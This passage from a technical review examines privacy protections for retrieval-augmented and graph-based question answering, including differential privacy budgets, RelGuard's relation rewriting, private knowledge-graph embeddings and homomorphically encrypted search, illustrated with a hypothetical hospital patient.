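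$$(1-p)^{t-1}$$

| Share of questions that charge the document | Half-life in questions | Chance it is available for question 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4 | almost none |
| 1% | 69 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 91% |

The formula is about documents, and the *Private-RAG* experiments used text, so its consequences for a knowledge graph are inferred and have not been measured. In a graph, the most-used records are the hubs. Suppose the unit of privacy is an entity with all its relations, and a quarter of the questions in a cancer hospital retrieve tamoxifen. Tamoxifen's privacy budget would probably run out within the first few questions. Once it dropped out, the software could no longer use it to connect Ana, or any other patient on the drug, to breast cancer. Questions that join several facts would be affected most.

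To keep such a hub available for 100 questions, the operator would have to let it contribute to about 25 answers. A total ε of 10 would then allow 0.4 per answer, well below what the text methods needed.

Making each relation the unit would spread the charges without removing the problem. One question about Dr Lee would retrieve her relations to her four hundred patients and charge each relation. With $M$ = 1, a question asked a minute later about Ana's doctor would retrieve nothing.

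Following links also undermines the proof behind per-document budgets, which requires each record to pass the threshold on its own score. If the search reaches "Dr Lee, works in, oncology" only through "Ana, treated by, Dr Lee", then deleting the triple about Ana changes whether the system retrieves the oncology triple and deducts from its budget. The operator could score every triple separately against the question, but the system would then miss two-step connections, as ordinary RAG does.

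Some hubs don't need a privacy budget, because the software can use a public graph to look up facts such as what tamoxifen treats. Dr Lee's patient list is private, so it still needs one. RelGuard, the method in *Differentially Private GraphRAG*, uses its whole budget before indexing, so answering questions doesn't use any more.

### Who shares a budget?

An operator could give each user a separate privacy budget, which seems fair and is easy to run alongside permissions, but the guarantee weakens if users combine what they retrieve. Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, studied systems that add Gaussian noise to similarity scores and give each account its own ε. If $k$ accounts search the same index and pool their results, the joint ε grows roughly with $\sqrt{k}$. With ε = 1 per account, Burnat puts the joint ε at about 3.16 for ten accounts and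 7.07 for fifty. These figures omit a second term in the paper's bound, which could add up to about 0.7 for ten accounts and 3.6 for fifty.

The square-root growth requires each account's budget to consist of many small, noisy steps. For answers at ε = 10, the ε values add, so ten colleagues who each get one answer reach a combined ε of 100.

In practice the users may learn much less than the bound allows. Burnat planted a passage in a store of a million passages and tested whether users could detect it from the top five results. Even at ε = 16 per account, AUC rose only from 0.500 with one account to 0.539 with twenty. Like ScoreShield's guarantee, this result covers only the search step.

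Separate budgets can fail even if nobody colludes. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a proposed web standard that lets advertisers measure how well their advertisements work. Each advertiser has its own budget for data held in people's browsers. But what one advertiser learns affects which advertisements people see next, which creates new data that other advertisers query. In the worst case, the privacy loss to an advertiser exceeds its budget by an amount that grows with the number of other advertisers.

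A hospital has the same kind of loop. Suppose a doctor's question reveals that several patients on one ward are reacting badly to a drug, and she orders tests. The test records enter the graph, and a receptionist with a separate privacy budget can use them to learn something about the answer the doctor received.

Adding a shared limit on top of the separate budgets doesn't fix them, because a refusal can reveal what others have asked. Tholoniat and colleagues conclude that only a single budget covering everyone supports a sound guarantee. MuRAG's budgets already work this way, because they are attached to the documents and all users share them.

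One person can use up a shared budget. In advertising, a malicious site could use many fake domains to exhaust a user's budget and so block honest measurement. Tholoniat and colleagues limit how much of the budget each site can use and how many sites a single user action can bring in, and the draft standard has adopted their method. With MuRAG at $M$ = 1, a single question from a nosy acquaintance can use up Ana's letter before her doctor needs it. A hospital knows who its users are, so it can punish abuse more easily than a browser can. But ordinary use also consumes the budget, and a busy ward could exhaust it in a morning.

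### When the data change

Records change every day, and rebuilding a private system from scratch uses more of the old records' privacy budget. With an ε of 1 per rebuild, twelve monthly rebuilds add up to an ε of 12. An operator could keep the total fixed by giving each rebuild half the budget of the one before, but the twelfth would then get 1/4,096 of the total, and its output would be almost pure noise.

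*PriDyG* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2026) keeps the noisy totals it has already computed and adds noisy totals only for each new batch of links. Each link belongs to one batch, so its privacy loss stays the same however many updates follow. On four public graphs of papers and products, this method was more accurate than shrinking the privacy budget and about as accurate as rebuilding every time, with up to a thousandth of the privacy loss.

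In exchange for this saving, the method may lose longer connections. It keeps everything one step away but is guaranteed to keep only half of what is two steps away, and noise builds up with each update. Xia and colleagues compensate with a language model that reads the text attached to each entity, which they treat as public. A hospital couldn't do that, because its text is private. Their experiments tested entity classification and link prediction, not question answering. The method also handles only additions, so it can't remove the old relation if Ana stops taking tamoxifen.

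The same applies to synthetic text. If the operator generates a second batch of texts from new letters only, each letter still incurs privacy loss only once. But if Ana has letters in both batches, her total privacy loss doubles.

Per-document budgets have a similar gap, because Ana's next letter gets a full budget even if it only repeats that she takes tamoxifen. Resetting a budget has the same effect. In Burnat's model, each account gets a new budget at the start of every audit period, so an ε of 10 that resets monthly over the same letters allows a total ε of 120 in a year.

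## What does differential privacy cost when the source is a graph?

RelGuard does not need to count questions because it adds all its noise to the documents before indexing. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* presents RelGuard as the first differentially private method for graph RAG. A user can still rebuild the graph by asking many questions, but many relations in the rebuilt graph will be false.

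### How RelGuard rewrites the documents

RelGuard has four steps:

1. A language model lists the triples that the documents state. It merges different names for one entity and different wordings of one relation, so "works at" and "is employed by" count as the same. It also records every place where each triple occurs.
2. Each entity gets one of eleven types, such as person, organisation or product. For each triple, a model then writes ten relations that could hold between entities of those types.
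3. For each triple, the software randomly draws either one of the ten candidates or a deletion. Candidates close in meaning to the true relation are more likely.
4. The software writes the drawn relation into every sentence that states the triple. If it drew a deletion, it removes those sentences. The graph RAG system then indexes the rewritten documents.

The candidates depend only on the types because a list based on the true relation would hint at it. For "Ana, takes, tamoxifen" the types are person and product, and the candidates might include "takes", "sells" and "is allergic to". But the model that writes the list isn't given the triple, so it may leave out "takes", and then any relation drawn for Ana's record will be wrong.

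If the true relation is $r$, the software draws candidate $r'$ with probability

$$\Pr[r' \mid r] = \frac{e^{-\varepsilon\, d(r,r')/2}}{\sum_{c} e^{-\varepsilon\, d(r,c)/2} + e^{-\varepsilon\lambda/2}}$$

The sum runs over the ten candidates. The distance $d$ between two relations is half the straight-line distance between their embeddings, after scaling both to length 1, so it is 0 for identical relations and at most 1. The last term is the weight of a deletion. The operator fixes λ in advance, and it was 1 in the main tests.

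Suppose "takes" is among the candidates and the other nine are at distance 0.5. At ε = 5, "takes" has weight 1, each false relation has weight $e^{-1.25}$, or about 0.29, and deletion has weight $e^{-2.5}$, or about 0.08. The weights add to 3.66, so the true relation is kept with probability 1/3.66, or 27%.

| ε | True relation survives | False relation replaces it | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.3% | 42.3% | 0.4% |
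| 5 | 27.3% | 70.4% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 81.4% | 7.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.3% | 81.8% | 8.9% |

At every ε, the true relation is more likely to be drawn than any single false one, but there are nine false relations, and together they can be more likely than the true one. At ε = 0.1, the draw is close to an even choice among eleven outcomes.

### False statements about real people

In this example, about seven in ten relations come out false at ε = 5, and many of these will be plausible statements about real people. "Ana takes tamoxifen" may become "Ana is allergic to tamoxifen". RelGuard writes the same false relation wherever the triple occurred, here in all forty letters, so neither an outsider nor Ana's doctor can find the truth by comparing mentions.

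When the noise is too strong, the model answers without the store under DP-KSA, whereas RelGuard's documents still contain an answer, and the model cannot detect that it is false. This makes RelGuard unsuitable for looking up one patient's drugs. It could suit questions where the exact relation matters less, such as which companies have dealings with each other.

An operator can't avoid the false statements by deleting triples alone. If the software only removed some triples at random, every surviving statement would be true, and an outsider who read "Ana takes tamoxifen" could be sure of it.

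### What an outsider still recovered

The researchers tested RelGuard with three graph RAG systems, LightRAG, PathRAG and HippoRAG 2. PathRAG retrieves chains of relations, and HippoRAG 2 ranks passages by how closely the graph connects them to facts that match the question. The documents and questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers in the main tests.

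The outsider in these tests knew the name of every entity but none of the relations, and could only ask questions and read the answers. The researchers used the reconstruction methods GRASP and the targeted version of GraphSteal to recover everything linked to a chosen entity. They scored the results with connection F1, which counts a link as correct if the two entities really are linked, and relation F1, which also requires the relation to have the right meaning. GPT-4o-mini judged the meaning and accepted a broader relation, such as "family member" for "spouse".

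The experiments compare RelGuard at ε = 5 with four safeguards that carry no privacy guarantee. Two are instructions to the model, one to paraphrase only the relevant evidence and one not to disclose what it retrieved. ID Alignment gives all retrieved records the same number, which makes them harder to tell apart. Decoy adds false entity names beside the true ones and tells the model to ignore them. The table gives results against GRASP for two of the six combinations of system and question set. Lower is better for connection and relation F1, and higher is better for answer F1.

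| Safeguard | LightRAG, 2WikiMultiHopQA: connections | Relations | Answers | HippoRAG 2, HotpotQA: connections | Relations | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.63 | 84.26 | 49.48 | 70.92 | 62.48 | 71.91 |
| Paraphrasing | 88.76 | 83.33 | 46.37 | 70.62 | 62.60 | 71.98 |
| ID Alignment | 87.28 | 83.36 | 46.53 | 70.68 | 62.13 | 72.03 |
| Decoy | 85.57 | 80.06 | 49.09 | 54.75 | 48.00 | 71.19 |
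| Instruction not to disclose | 86.93 | 83.61 | 48.17 | 68.81 | 58.88 | 71.14 |
| RelGuard, ε = 5 | 83.30 | 40.94 | 44.85 | 45.03 | 13.63 | 67.25 |

With LightRAG, RelGuard halved relation F1, while none of the four other safeguards reduced it by more than about 4 points. But RelGuard reduced connection F1 by only about 6 points, so the outsider could still find most of the entities linked to the target. RelGuard had the lowest relation F1 in all twelve combinations of system, question set and attack, and the lowest connection F1 in eleven.

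Decoy did well with HippoRAG 2 on HotpotQA, where it cut connection F1 by 16 points and answer F1 by less than 1. Against GraphSteal on the same system and questions, it cut connection F1 by only 7 points, so its protection depends heavily on the attack. An operator who mainly wants to make extraction harder might still prefer Decoy to RelGuard, because Decoy leaves the stored facts true.

The next table shows how RelGuard's results on 2WikiMultiHopQA changed with ε, again against GRASP.

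| ε | LightRAG: connections | Relations | Answers | HippoRAG 2: connections | Relations | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 89.63 | 84.26 | 49.48 | 76.99 | 68.51 | 70.50 |
| 10 | 88.79 | 47.26 | 46.73 | 76.39 | 20.14 | 62.99 |
| 5 | 83.30 | 40.94 | 44.85 | 69.75 | 19.61 | 61.53 |
| 1 | 65.45 | 28.71 | 45.17 | 59.39 | 18.12 | 53.40 |
| 0.1 | 59.01 | 25.41 | 45.06 | 49.73 | 11.01 | 52.75 |

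HippoRAG 2 gave much better answers than LightRAG without differential privacy but lost more with it, nearly 9 points at ε = 5 and 18 at ε = 0.1. LightRAG lost about 4.6 points at ε = 5 and nothing further at smaller values, so an operator using it on similar data could choose a smaller ε for stronger privacy without getting worse answers. The losses were broadly similar when Gemini-2.5-Flash replaced GPT-4o-mini. With Gemini and HippoRAG 2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, answer F1 fell from 65.10 to 55.31 at ε = 5.

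The noise can't account for all of the measured protection. With HippoRAG 2, relation F1 had already fallen from 68.51 to 20.14 at ε = 10, where more than half of the relations survive in the example above. This is probably because the true relation was often missing from its list of candidates. Tests with different numbers of candidates support this explanation. If the true relation were always on the list, it should survive less often as candidates are added, because there are more alternatives to choose from. But when the researchers raised the number from 5 to 20 with LightRAG at ε = 5, relation F1 rose from 37.24 to 43.59. A longer list is more likely to include the true relation or something close to it.

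Some meaning also gets through in ways that the noise doesn't affect. With LightRAG at ε = 0.1, relation F1 was 25.41 and connection F1 was 59.01, so roughly two in five of the links that the outsider found had the right meaning. The random draw alone would keep the true relation about one time in ten. Some of the facts may have been in GPT-4o-mini's training data, since they come from Wikipedia, and the judge accepted broader relations, which would add a few more matches. Other facts may have stayed in sentences that RelGuard didn't change. In a hospital, the model would have no prior information about the patients, but the text would still contain unchanged sentences.

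The attacks in these tests were not adapted to RelGuard. An outsider who knew how it worked could discount implausible relations. Suppose the outsider thinks that a patient linked to tamoxifen has a 90% chance of taking it and a 10% chance of being allergic to it. If they then read "Ana is allergic to tamoxifen" in RelGuard's documents at ε = 5, they should still put the chance that she takes it at about 72%, given the distances from the earlier example.

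### Deleting instead of replacing

Low values of ε protected connections better mainly because deletions became more common. With LightRAG on 2WikiMultiHopQA at ε = 1, connection F1 was 89.84 without the deletion option and 65.45 with it. This effect is large given that a deletion had a probability of only about 7% in the example, probably because RelGuard removes whole sentences. If a sentence states five triples, a deletion drawn for any one of them removes the sentence, and the chance of that is about 31%.

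A smaller λ also makes deletions more likely. The researchers tested different values of λ for LightRAG on 2WikiMultiHopQA at ε = 5. Answer F1 was 46.35 at λ = 0.01, peaked at 48.93 at λ = 0.1, and fell to 44.85 at λ = 1 and 44.07 at λ = 2. The peak is close to the score of 49.48 without protection. The researchers suggest that a false relation can mislead the model more than a missing one. A doctor could be similarly misled if told falsely that Ana is allergic to her own drug.

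The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the 4.08-point advantage of λ = 0.1 over the default could be partly chance. At λ = 2, the software would draw a deletion only about 0.2% of the time in the example, which is almost the same as having no deletion option. Yet answer F1 was 44.07 at λ = 2 and 47.52 with the option removed, a difference of 3.45 points.

The benefit for privacy is clearer. At λ = 0.01, connection F1 was 51.87 and relation F1 was 20.12. The relation F1 was about half its value at the default setting, and the answers were no worse than at that setting. The formal guarantee is the same for every λ, because a deletion has the same weight whatever the true relation is, so an operator could choose a λ far below 1 without weakening the guarantee. If λ is too low, the deletions would leave too little to answer from, and the drop in answer F1 from λ = 0.1 to 0.01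 may be the start of that.

### Are the answers better than with no retrieval?

*Differentially Private GraphRAG* gives no score in its main results or appendix for a model that answers without the documents. The nearest substitute is in *From RAG to Memory* (2025), which introduced HippoRAG 2. It reports GPT-4o-mini's answer F1 on the same two question sets, with HippoRAG 2 and without retrieval.

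| Setting | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, *From RAG to Memory* | 36.3 | 41.0 |
| HippoRAG 2, *From RAG to Memory* | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 without protection, RelGuard tests | 70.50 | 71.91 |
| HippoRAG 2 with RelGuard, ε = 5 | 61.53 | 67.25 |
| HippoRAG 2 with RelGuard, ε = 0.1 | 52.75 | 63.30 |

HippoRAG 2's unprotected scores in the two papers agree to within a point, so the comparison is reasonable for that system. It is much less reliable for LightRAG, which scored 12.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA in *From RAG to Memory* and 49.48 in the RelGuard tests.

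With HippoRAG 2, RelGuard probably beats the no-retrieval baseline by about 16 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 22 on HotpotQA, even at ε = 0.1. The methods that protect whole documents gained only a few points at a much larger ε, but they protect more than RelGuard does. At ε = 0.1, RelGuard's random draw keeps roughly one true relation in ten, so the good answers must come largely from text that RelGuard doesn't protect.

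*From RAG to Memory* gives an example question that asks for the birthday of a film's director. RelGuard's instructions for extracting triples exclude dates, so a sentence giving the director's date of birth stays unchanged unless a deletion removes it. RelGuard may change "directed by" to another relation, but the film and the director remain linked, and a model can guess the original relation. In a hospital, Ana's date of birth would stay in the documents in the same way.

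### What the guarantee covers

RelGuard guarantees relation differential privacy, which is metric differential privacy with $d$ as the distance between two relations that could hold between the same two entities. At ε = 5, swapping one relation for another at distance 0.5 can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. This limits how confidently an outsider who already knows that Ana and tamoxifen are linked can tell "takes" from "sells".

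The guarantee doesn't cover whether the link exists. RelGuard changes or deletes relations already in the documents but never adds one between unconnected entities, so if the rewritten documents connect Ana to tamoxifen in any way, the original documents did too. That connection reveals most of Ana's secret, since few people have any connection to a breast cancer drug without taking, prescribing or selling it. A link to an oncologist would reveal nearly as much.

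Hiding which links exist would require adding false ones, and a graph has far more unlinked pairs than linked ones. Liu and colleagues' medical graph has about 75 million possible pairs but only 28,046 real relations. Answering yes or no for each pair at ε = 5 would produce a wrong answer only 0.67% of the time, but would still create about 500,000 false links.

The distances also add up over all the relations in a document. Two versions of a patient's record with 600 relations, as in MediGRAF, are 300 apart if every relation differs by 0.5. Even at ε = 0.1, the probability of a given output can then differ between the two versions by a factor of e^30, or about ten trillion. RelGuard therefore protects single relations but offers no meaningful guarantee for a whole person.

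The guarantee assumes that all mentions of a triple share one draw. If an operator processed Ana's forty letters separately at ε = 5, about eleven would keep "takes" and each false relation would appear in about three, so an outsider could find the true relation by counting. To prevent this, the operator would have to process all the letters together and store each draw for later letters, which requires a table linking the true relations to the false ones.

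Everything rests on the language model that extracts the triples. The proof compares only documents that are identical except for the relations the model found, and it leaves out several things that matter in medical records:

- None of the eleven entity types is a disease, and the model extracts only entities of those types. "Ana has breast cancer" would therefore stay in the documents unless the operator added a type for diseases.
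- The instructions tell the model to skip mentions where no phrase expresses the relation explicitly, and not to return a preposition alone. "Ana is on tamoxifen" could well survive unchanged.
- The rest of each sentence stays. "Dr Lee treats Ana, who finished chemotherapy in March" might become "Dr Lee employs Ana, who finished chemotherapy in March".

An operator could easily fix the list of types. Missed mentions are harder to prevent, because nobody can be sure of finding every mention in a large collection, and a single missed one can reveal the relation whatever ε is.

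### What a deleted relation leaves behind

Deleting every mention of a relation may not hide it, because the surrounding facts remain. Bouguerra, Harrouche and colleagues tested this in *Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs* (2026), using FB15k-237, a public set of 310,116 triples from Freebase. They deleted one kind of relation for about 30% of the entities that had it and left it visible for the rest. They then trained software on the visible cases to recognise typical patterns, such as how many neighbours two entities share, and used it to rank the possible answers for the hidden ones.

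The software ranked a true genre first for 74% of 563 films. When the relation linked award nominees, it ranked a true answer first for 46% of 112 entities. The rate was zero for a rare relation between specialisms, which had only 122 triples in the whole graph, but only three cases could be tested. Bouguerra and colleagues also found that entities with many links were more exposed.

The genre result probably overstates the risk somewhat. The baseline was random ranking, and guessing a common genre such as drama for every film would also beat it. The attacker also had the whole remaining graph, which a user of a graph RAG system would first have to extract.

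A hospital could easily create similar conditions, though, by deleting the diagnosis of every patient who objects to its use and keeping the others. The remaining records would show which links breast cancer patients usually have, and Ana's links to tamoxifen and Dr Lee match. RelGuard deletes relations at random and makes many of the surviving ones false, which should make such patterns harder to learn, but the researchers didn't test it against this kind of inference.

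### Sharing a graph as numbers

Organisations that can't share their triples can share embeddings instead. Software learns these from the triples themselves, unlike the text embeddings used for search. TransE, a widely used method, gives each entity and each relation a list of numbers and adjusts them until the subject plus the relation comes close to the object. If Ana is (1, 2), "takes" is (3, 1) and tamoxifen is (4, 3), then Ana plus "takes" equals tamoxifen exactly. If ibuprofen is (4, 0), it is 3 away from that sum, so "Ana, takes, ibuprofen" looks unlikely.

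A graph's embeddings encode its triples, so they can leak them. Differentially private embeddings go back at least to 2021, when *Differentially Private Federated Knowledge Graphs Embedding* (Peng, Li and colleagues) described a way for graph owners to improve their embeddings by exchanging noisy versions in pairs. The paper tested this on eleven public graphs, with an estimated ε of at most 2.73. For every graph, the exchange improved accuracy at telling true triples from false ones, by 0.48% to 17.85% over training alone. But Peng and colleagues didn't compare this with an exchange without noise, so we don't know how much accuracy the noise removed. The ε also applies to each pairing, and owners pair up repeatedly, so it doesn't bound the total privacy loss.

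Han, Dell'Aglio and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Differentially-Private Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, used a single triple as the unit of privacy. They explain that an embedding can't hide whether an entity is in the graph, since each entity has its own list of numbers. Their method lets the operator mark triples as confidential or unrestricted, and adds noise only when learning from the confidential ones. For the hospital, "tamoxifen, treats, breast cancer" could be unrestricted and "Ana, takes, tamoxifen" confidential. Protecting only the confidential triples gave more useful embeddings than protecting every triple.

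Noise badly degrades knowledge graph embedding models because they are large. *Quantifying and Defending against Privacy Threats on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) notes that TransE on FB15k-237 has about two million parameters, while a training step with 64 triples affects only about 1% of them. DP-SGD, the standard private training method, adds noise to all two million at every step. The paper's method, DP-FLames, privately selects the affected entities using propose-test-release, a technique DP-KSA also uses, and adds noise only to their parameters. An adaptive version reduces the noise as training levels off.

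Accuracy here is the share of incomplete triples for which the correct entity was among the software's ten best guesses. On FB15k-237 with TransE, it was 57.2% without differential privacy. At ε = 16, it was 25.2% with DP-SGD and 51.1% with the adaptive version of DP-FLames. The drop was much larger with another embedding method, RotatE, on a second graph, where accuracy fell from 79.9% to 45.4% at the same ε.

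Hu and colleagues also tested whether attacks could detect particular triples in another owner's graph. Without protection, the attacks reached F1 scores of 72 to 90. With DP-FLames, the average fell from 83.1 to 59.4. The test used 500 triples that were in the graph and 500 that weren't, so always answering "yes" would score 66.7. The attacks therefore did worse on average than that simple strategy, although an ε of 16 formally allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of almost nine million. Hu and colleagues also wrote that the privacy analyses in earlier work on private embeddings were not accurate enough for a rigorous guarantee, which casts doubt on the smaller ε that Peng and colleagues estimated.

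More recent work has examined what embeddings reveal through recommendations alone. Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, used a graph of film ratings to recommend five films to each user, then had a second model guess the user's gender from the list. On data from Yahoo Movies, the second model was right 70% of the time, compared with 52% when all five films were random. Replacing four of the five recommendations with random films lowered its accuracy to 61%, which removed only half of its advantage over random lists. It also lowered the quality of the recommendations from 1 to 0.47, on a scale where a wholly random list scored 0.32.

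## How does search on homomorphically encrypted data work, and what does it cost?

Differential privacy usually leaves the stored records readable to the host. Ordinary encryption protects records on a disk, but the host has to decrypt them before it can search them. Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets the host compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them and return an encrypted result that only the holder of a secret key can read. A hospital could then rent servers to search its records without letting the company that runs them read a patient's file or a doctor's question. Secret sharing, which splits data between several servers, has the same aim.

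The experiments so far search embeddings of texts, images and faces rather than triples. Graph RAG usually starts with the same kind of search.

### A toy inner product

A search scores each record with an inner product, the top half of the cosine formula. In the earlier example, the question was (3, 4) and Ana was (4, 3), so the inner product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24.

Suppose Ana's doctor picks a secret number, 1,009. To encrypt a value, her software adds a random multiple of 1,009 to it. The 3 becomes 3 + 57 × 1,009 = 57,516, and the 4 becomes 4 + 82 × 1,009 = 82,742. The host receives these two numbers, multiplies them by Ana's readable embedding and adds:

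$$4 \times 57{,}516 + 3 \times 82{,}742 = 478{,}290$$

The doctor's software divides the result by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, which is 24. The host never saw the 3, the 4 or the 24.

The host doesn't need to read Ana's embedding either. If the hospital has encrypted her (4, 3) in the same way, as 31,283 and 46,417, the host multiplies encrypted numbers by encrypted numbers and gets 5,639,908,442. Dividing that by 1,009 also leaves a remainder of 24.

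This toy scheme is easy to break. A host that guessed the values 3 and 4 could subtract them from the numbers it received and find that both results are multiples of 1,009. Real schemes prevent this by adding a small random error, called noise, to every encrypted number. Unlike the noise in differential privacy, this noise protects the key and is meant to have no visible effect on the answer.

### Approximate numbers, noise and depth

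Most encrypted search over embeddings uses the CKKS (Cheon-Kim-Kim-Song) scheme. It stores a decimal as a large whole number, so the noise that encryption adds changes only the last digits. For example, suppose 0.8 and 0.6 are stored as 800 and 600, and noise changes them to 801 and 598. Their sum is 1,399, close to the correct 1,400. Their product is 478,998, which the software divides by 1,000 to return to the original scale. The result is about 479, which represents 0.479 instead of 0.48. Real systems scale by about a trillion rather than a thousand, so the errors are far smaller.

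Each of these divisions uses up some of a fixed supply of digits, so the operator has to decide in advance how many multiplications can follow one another, a number called the multiplicative depth. A greater depth makes every encrypted record longer and every operation slower. Additions use up no digits and increase the noise only gradually. *PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies multiplication as the main cause of noise growth.

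Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, used a depth of 4 to score records and a depth of 11 to both score them and test the scores against a threshold. They calculate that at the lower depth, an embedding of 128 numbers takes up about 51 kilobytes, roughly 100 times its ordinary size. A million letters would need about 51 gigabytes, which is manageable, but their collection of 1.39 billion images would need 71 terabytes.

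CKKS packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted block, called a ciphertext, and the host works on all of them at once. The host can add two blocks, multiply them position by position, or rotate a block, which shifts every number along. To add up 1,024 products within a block, it rotates the block by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 places, adding the rotated copy to the block each time, which takes ten steps. Rotations and multiplications of two ciphertexts take the most computation, according to *Efficient Ranking, Order Statistics, and Sorting under CKKS* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024). Systems that hide only the question are faster because the host stores readable records and so avoids multiplying two ciphertexts.

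Scores computed under homomorphic encryption are accurate. In *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search*, Kurilenko (2026) scored 100 unencrypted embeddings of 672 numbers each against an encrypted question. The median server time was 224 milliseconds, and the largest error in 40,000 scores was 0.000033. Two records can swap places only if their true scores differ by at most twice that error, or about 0.00007. The top ten stayed in the same order for 385 of 400 questions.

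### Why ranking is harder than scoring

After scoring, the host has a list of encrypted scores and can't see which is highest. Additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials, which are smooth curves. A comparison such as "is Ana's score higher than tamoxifen's?" has an answer that jumps from 0 to 1, so the host has to approximate it with a polynomial. One that Mazzone and colleagues used is

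$$f(x) = \frac{35x - 35x^3 + 21x^5 - 5x^7}{16}$$

It pushes positive differences towards 1 and negative ones towards −1, and the host applies it repeatedly until the result is close enough to one of those values. In the earlier example, Ana scored 0.96 and tamoxifen 0.8, a difference of 0.16.

| Difference between two scores | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 7 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
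| 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

Each round uses about three levels of depth, so separating two records whose scores differ by 0.01 would take about 21 levels, compared with the 4 that Isozaki and colleagues needed for scoring. In a large store, the best matches often have scores that differ by much less than 0.01.

Ranking also needs many comparisons. Mazzone and colleagues compare every number in a list with every other and count how many each one beats. By packing all the comparisons together, they ranked 128 numbers in 5.76 seconds and sorted them in 78.64 seconds. Their method makes 16,384 comparisons for 128 numbers and would need ten billion for 100,000 records. Search systems therefore avoid ranking a whole store under encryption. They can narrow the search with an index, let the client (the computer that sent the query) decrypt and rank the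 scores, or replace ranking with a threshold.

### Walking through an encrypted index

PRAG (Li et al., April 2026) encrypts both the stored embeddings and the question. The client uploads encrypted embeddings, and the host groups similar ones into clusters without decrypting them. Within each cluster, the host builds an HNSW graph, which links each record to some of its nearest neighbours. This graph is only a search index and doesn't represent the relations in a knowledge graph. The client decrypts and keeps the centre of each cluster.

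In PRAG-I, the mode that runs wholly on encrypted data, a question goes through these steps:

1. The client compares the question with the cluster centres on its own machine and picks the closest clusters.
2. A language model on the client's side writes several narrower questions for each cluster, and the client encrypts their embeddings.
3. The host moves through each chosen cluster from neighbour to neighbour, computing encrypted scores. Instead of comparing scores exactly, it uses a polynomial to give closer neighbours more weight.
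4. The host returns the candidates. The client merges the lists and looks up the text in its own copy of the records.

In PRAG-II, the client helps with the ranking. At each stage the host sends it encrypted distances, and the client decrypts them and replies with the record to visit next. This makes the comparisons exact, but the two sides exchange many more messages.

Li and colleagues tested both modes on 100,000 records from TriviaQA, retrieving ten per question. PRAG-I took 1.29 seconds, exchanged about 4 megabytes and had a recall of 72.45%. PRAG-II took 7.91 seconds, exchanged about 79 megabytes and had a recall of 74.45%. The two-point difference roughly measures how much the polynomial comparisons reduce recall.

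Both modes missed about a quarter of what they should have found, and Li and colleagues don't show why. They write that PRAG-II closely approximates an unencrypted search, but they report no recall for an unencrypted search of the same records. They also don't state whether recall counts matches with an exact search or passages that contain the answer. The most likely cause of the misses is the index. To keep the noise under control while building it, they ran only a few rounds of clustering and searched less thoroughly for each record's neighbours. If the index is the cause, encryption lowered recall indirectly, by forcing them to use a coarser one.

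The time Li and colleagues report for building their index is also hard to believe. They estimate that it takes 10 to 100 million encrypted inner products, yet they built it in 398 seconds on eight virtual processor cores, which leaves 4 to 40 microseconds for each. Kurilenko's software took about 1,400 microseconds per score on an ordinary processor, for the easier task of comparing an encrypted question with unencrypted records. Isozaki and colleagues reached about 7 microseconds, but on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Li and colleagues' time per question is more plausible, since a question needs only a few hundred inner products.

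The published PRAG-I protocol also doesn't specify how the host determines where to go next. The host can't read the weights, so it can't identify the neighbour with the largest one.

### A threshold instead of a ranking

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *GoldenRetriever*, drop ranking altogether. The host selects every record that scores above a fixed threshold, so it needs one test per record instead of a comparison for every pair. The records stay readable on the host, and the encryption hides only the question, the scores and the selection. The model provider creates the keys and publishes one that anyone can use to encrypt, while keeping the key that decrypts. The search then works as follows:

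1. The client encrypts the question's embedding with the published key and sends it to the host.
2. The host computes an encrypted score for every record.
3. A polynomial turns each score into a number close to 1 if it is above the threshold and close to 0 if it isn't.
4. A second polynomial pushes these numbers much closer to exactly 1 or 0.
5. The host stores the text of each record as a list of token numbers. It multiplies every token number by its record's 1 or 0 and sends all the results, so that it never learns which records passed.
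6. The model provider decrypts them, discards the records that consist of zeros, and uses the rest to write an answer.

The second polynomial is necessary because text, unlike a score, has to come back exactly. Suppose the first polynomial gives 0.98 for a selected record, and one of its tokens is number 60,000. The product is 58,800, which is a different word. The second polynomial is

$$f(x) = 35x^4 - 84x^5 + 70x^6 - 20x^7$$

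The polynomial turns 0.98 into 0.9999947, so the product becomes 59,999.68, which rounds correctly to 60,000. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the highest token numbers would round to the wrong token, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that larger vocabularies may need a longer polynomial.

In a test on 50 questions with 100 candidate records each, the threshold method, encrypted ranking and unencrypted search all found every relevant record and recovered every token correctly. The threshold method took 1,051.8 seconds per question (about 17.5 minutes), encrypted ranking took 16,579.9 seconds (about 4.6 hours), and unencrypted search took 3.7 seconds.

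The perfect recall is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a real store, because the test was easy. Only two of the 100 candidates were relevant, and the other 98 came from unrelated questions. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 both selected only the two relevant records, so the irrelevant ones must have scored far lower. At 0.7 the method missed half of the relevant records. In a cancer hospital, thousands of letters resemble the one about Ana's tamoxifen, so no threshold would separate hers as cleanly.

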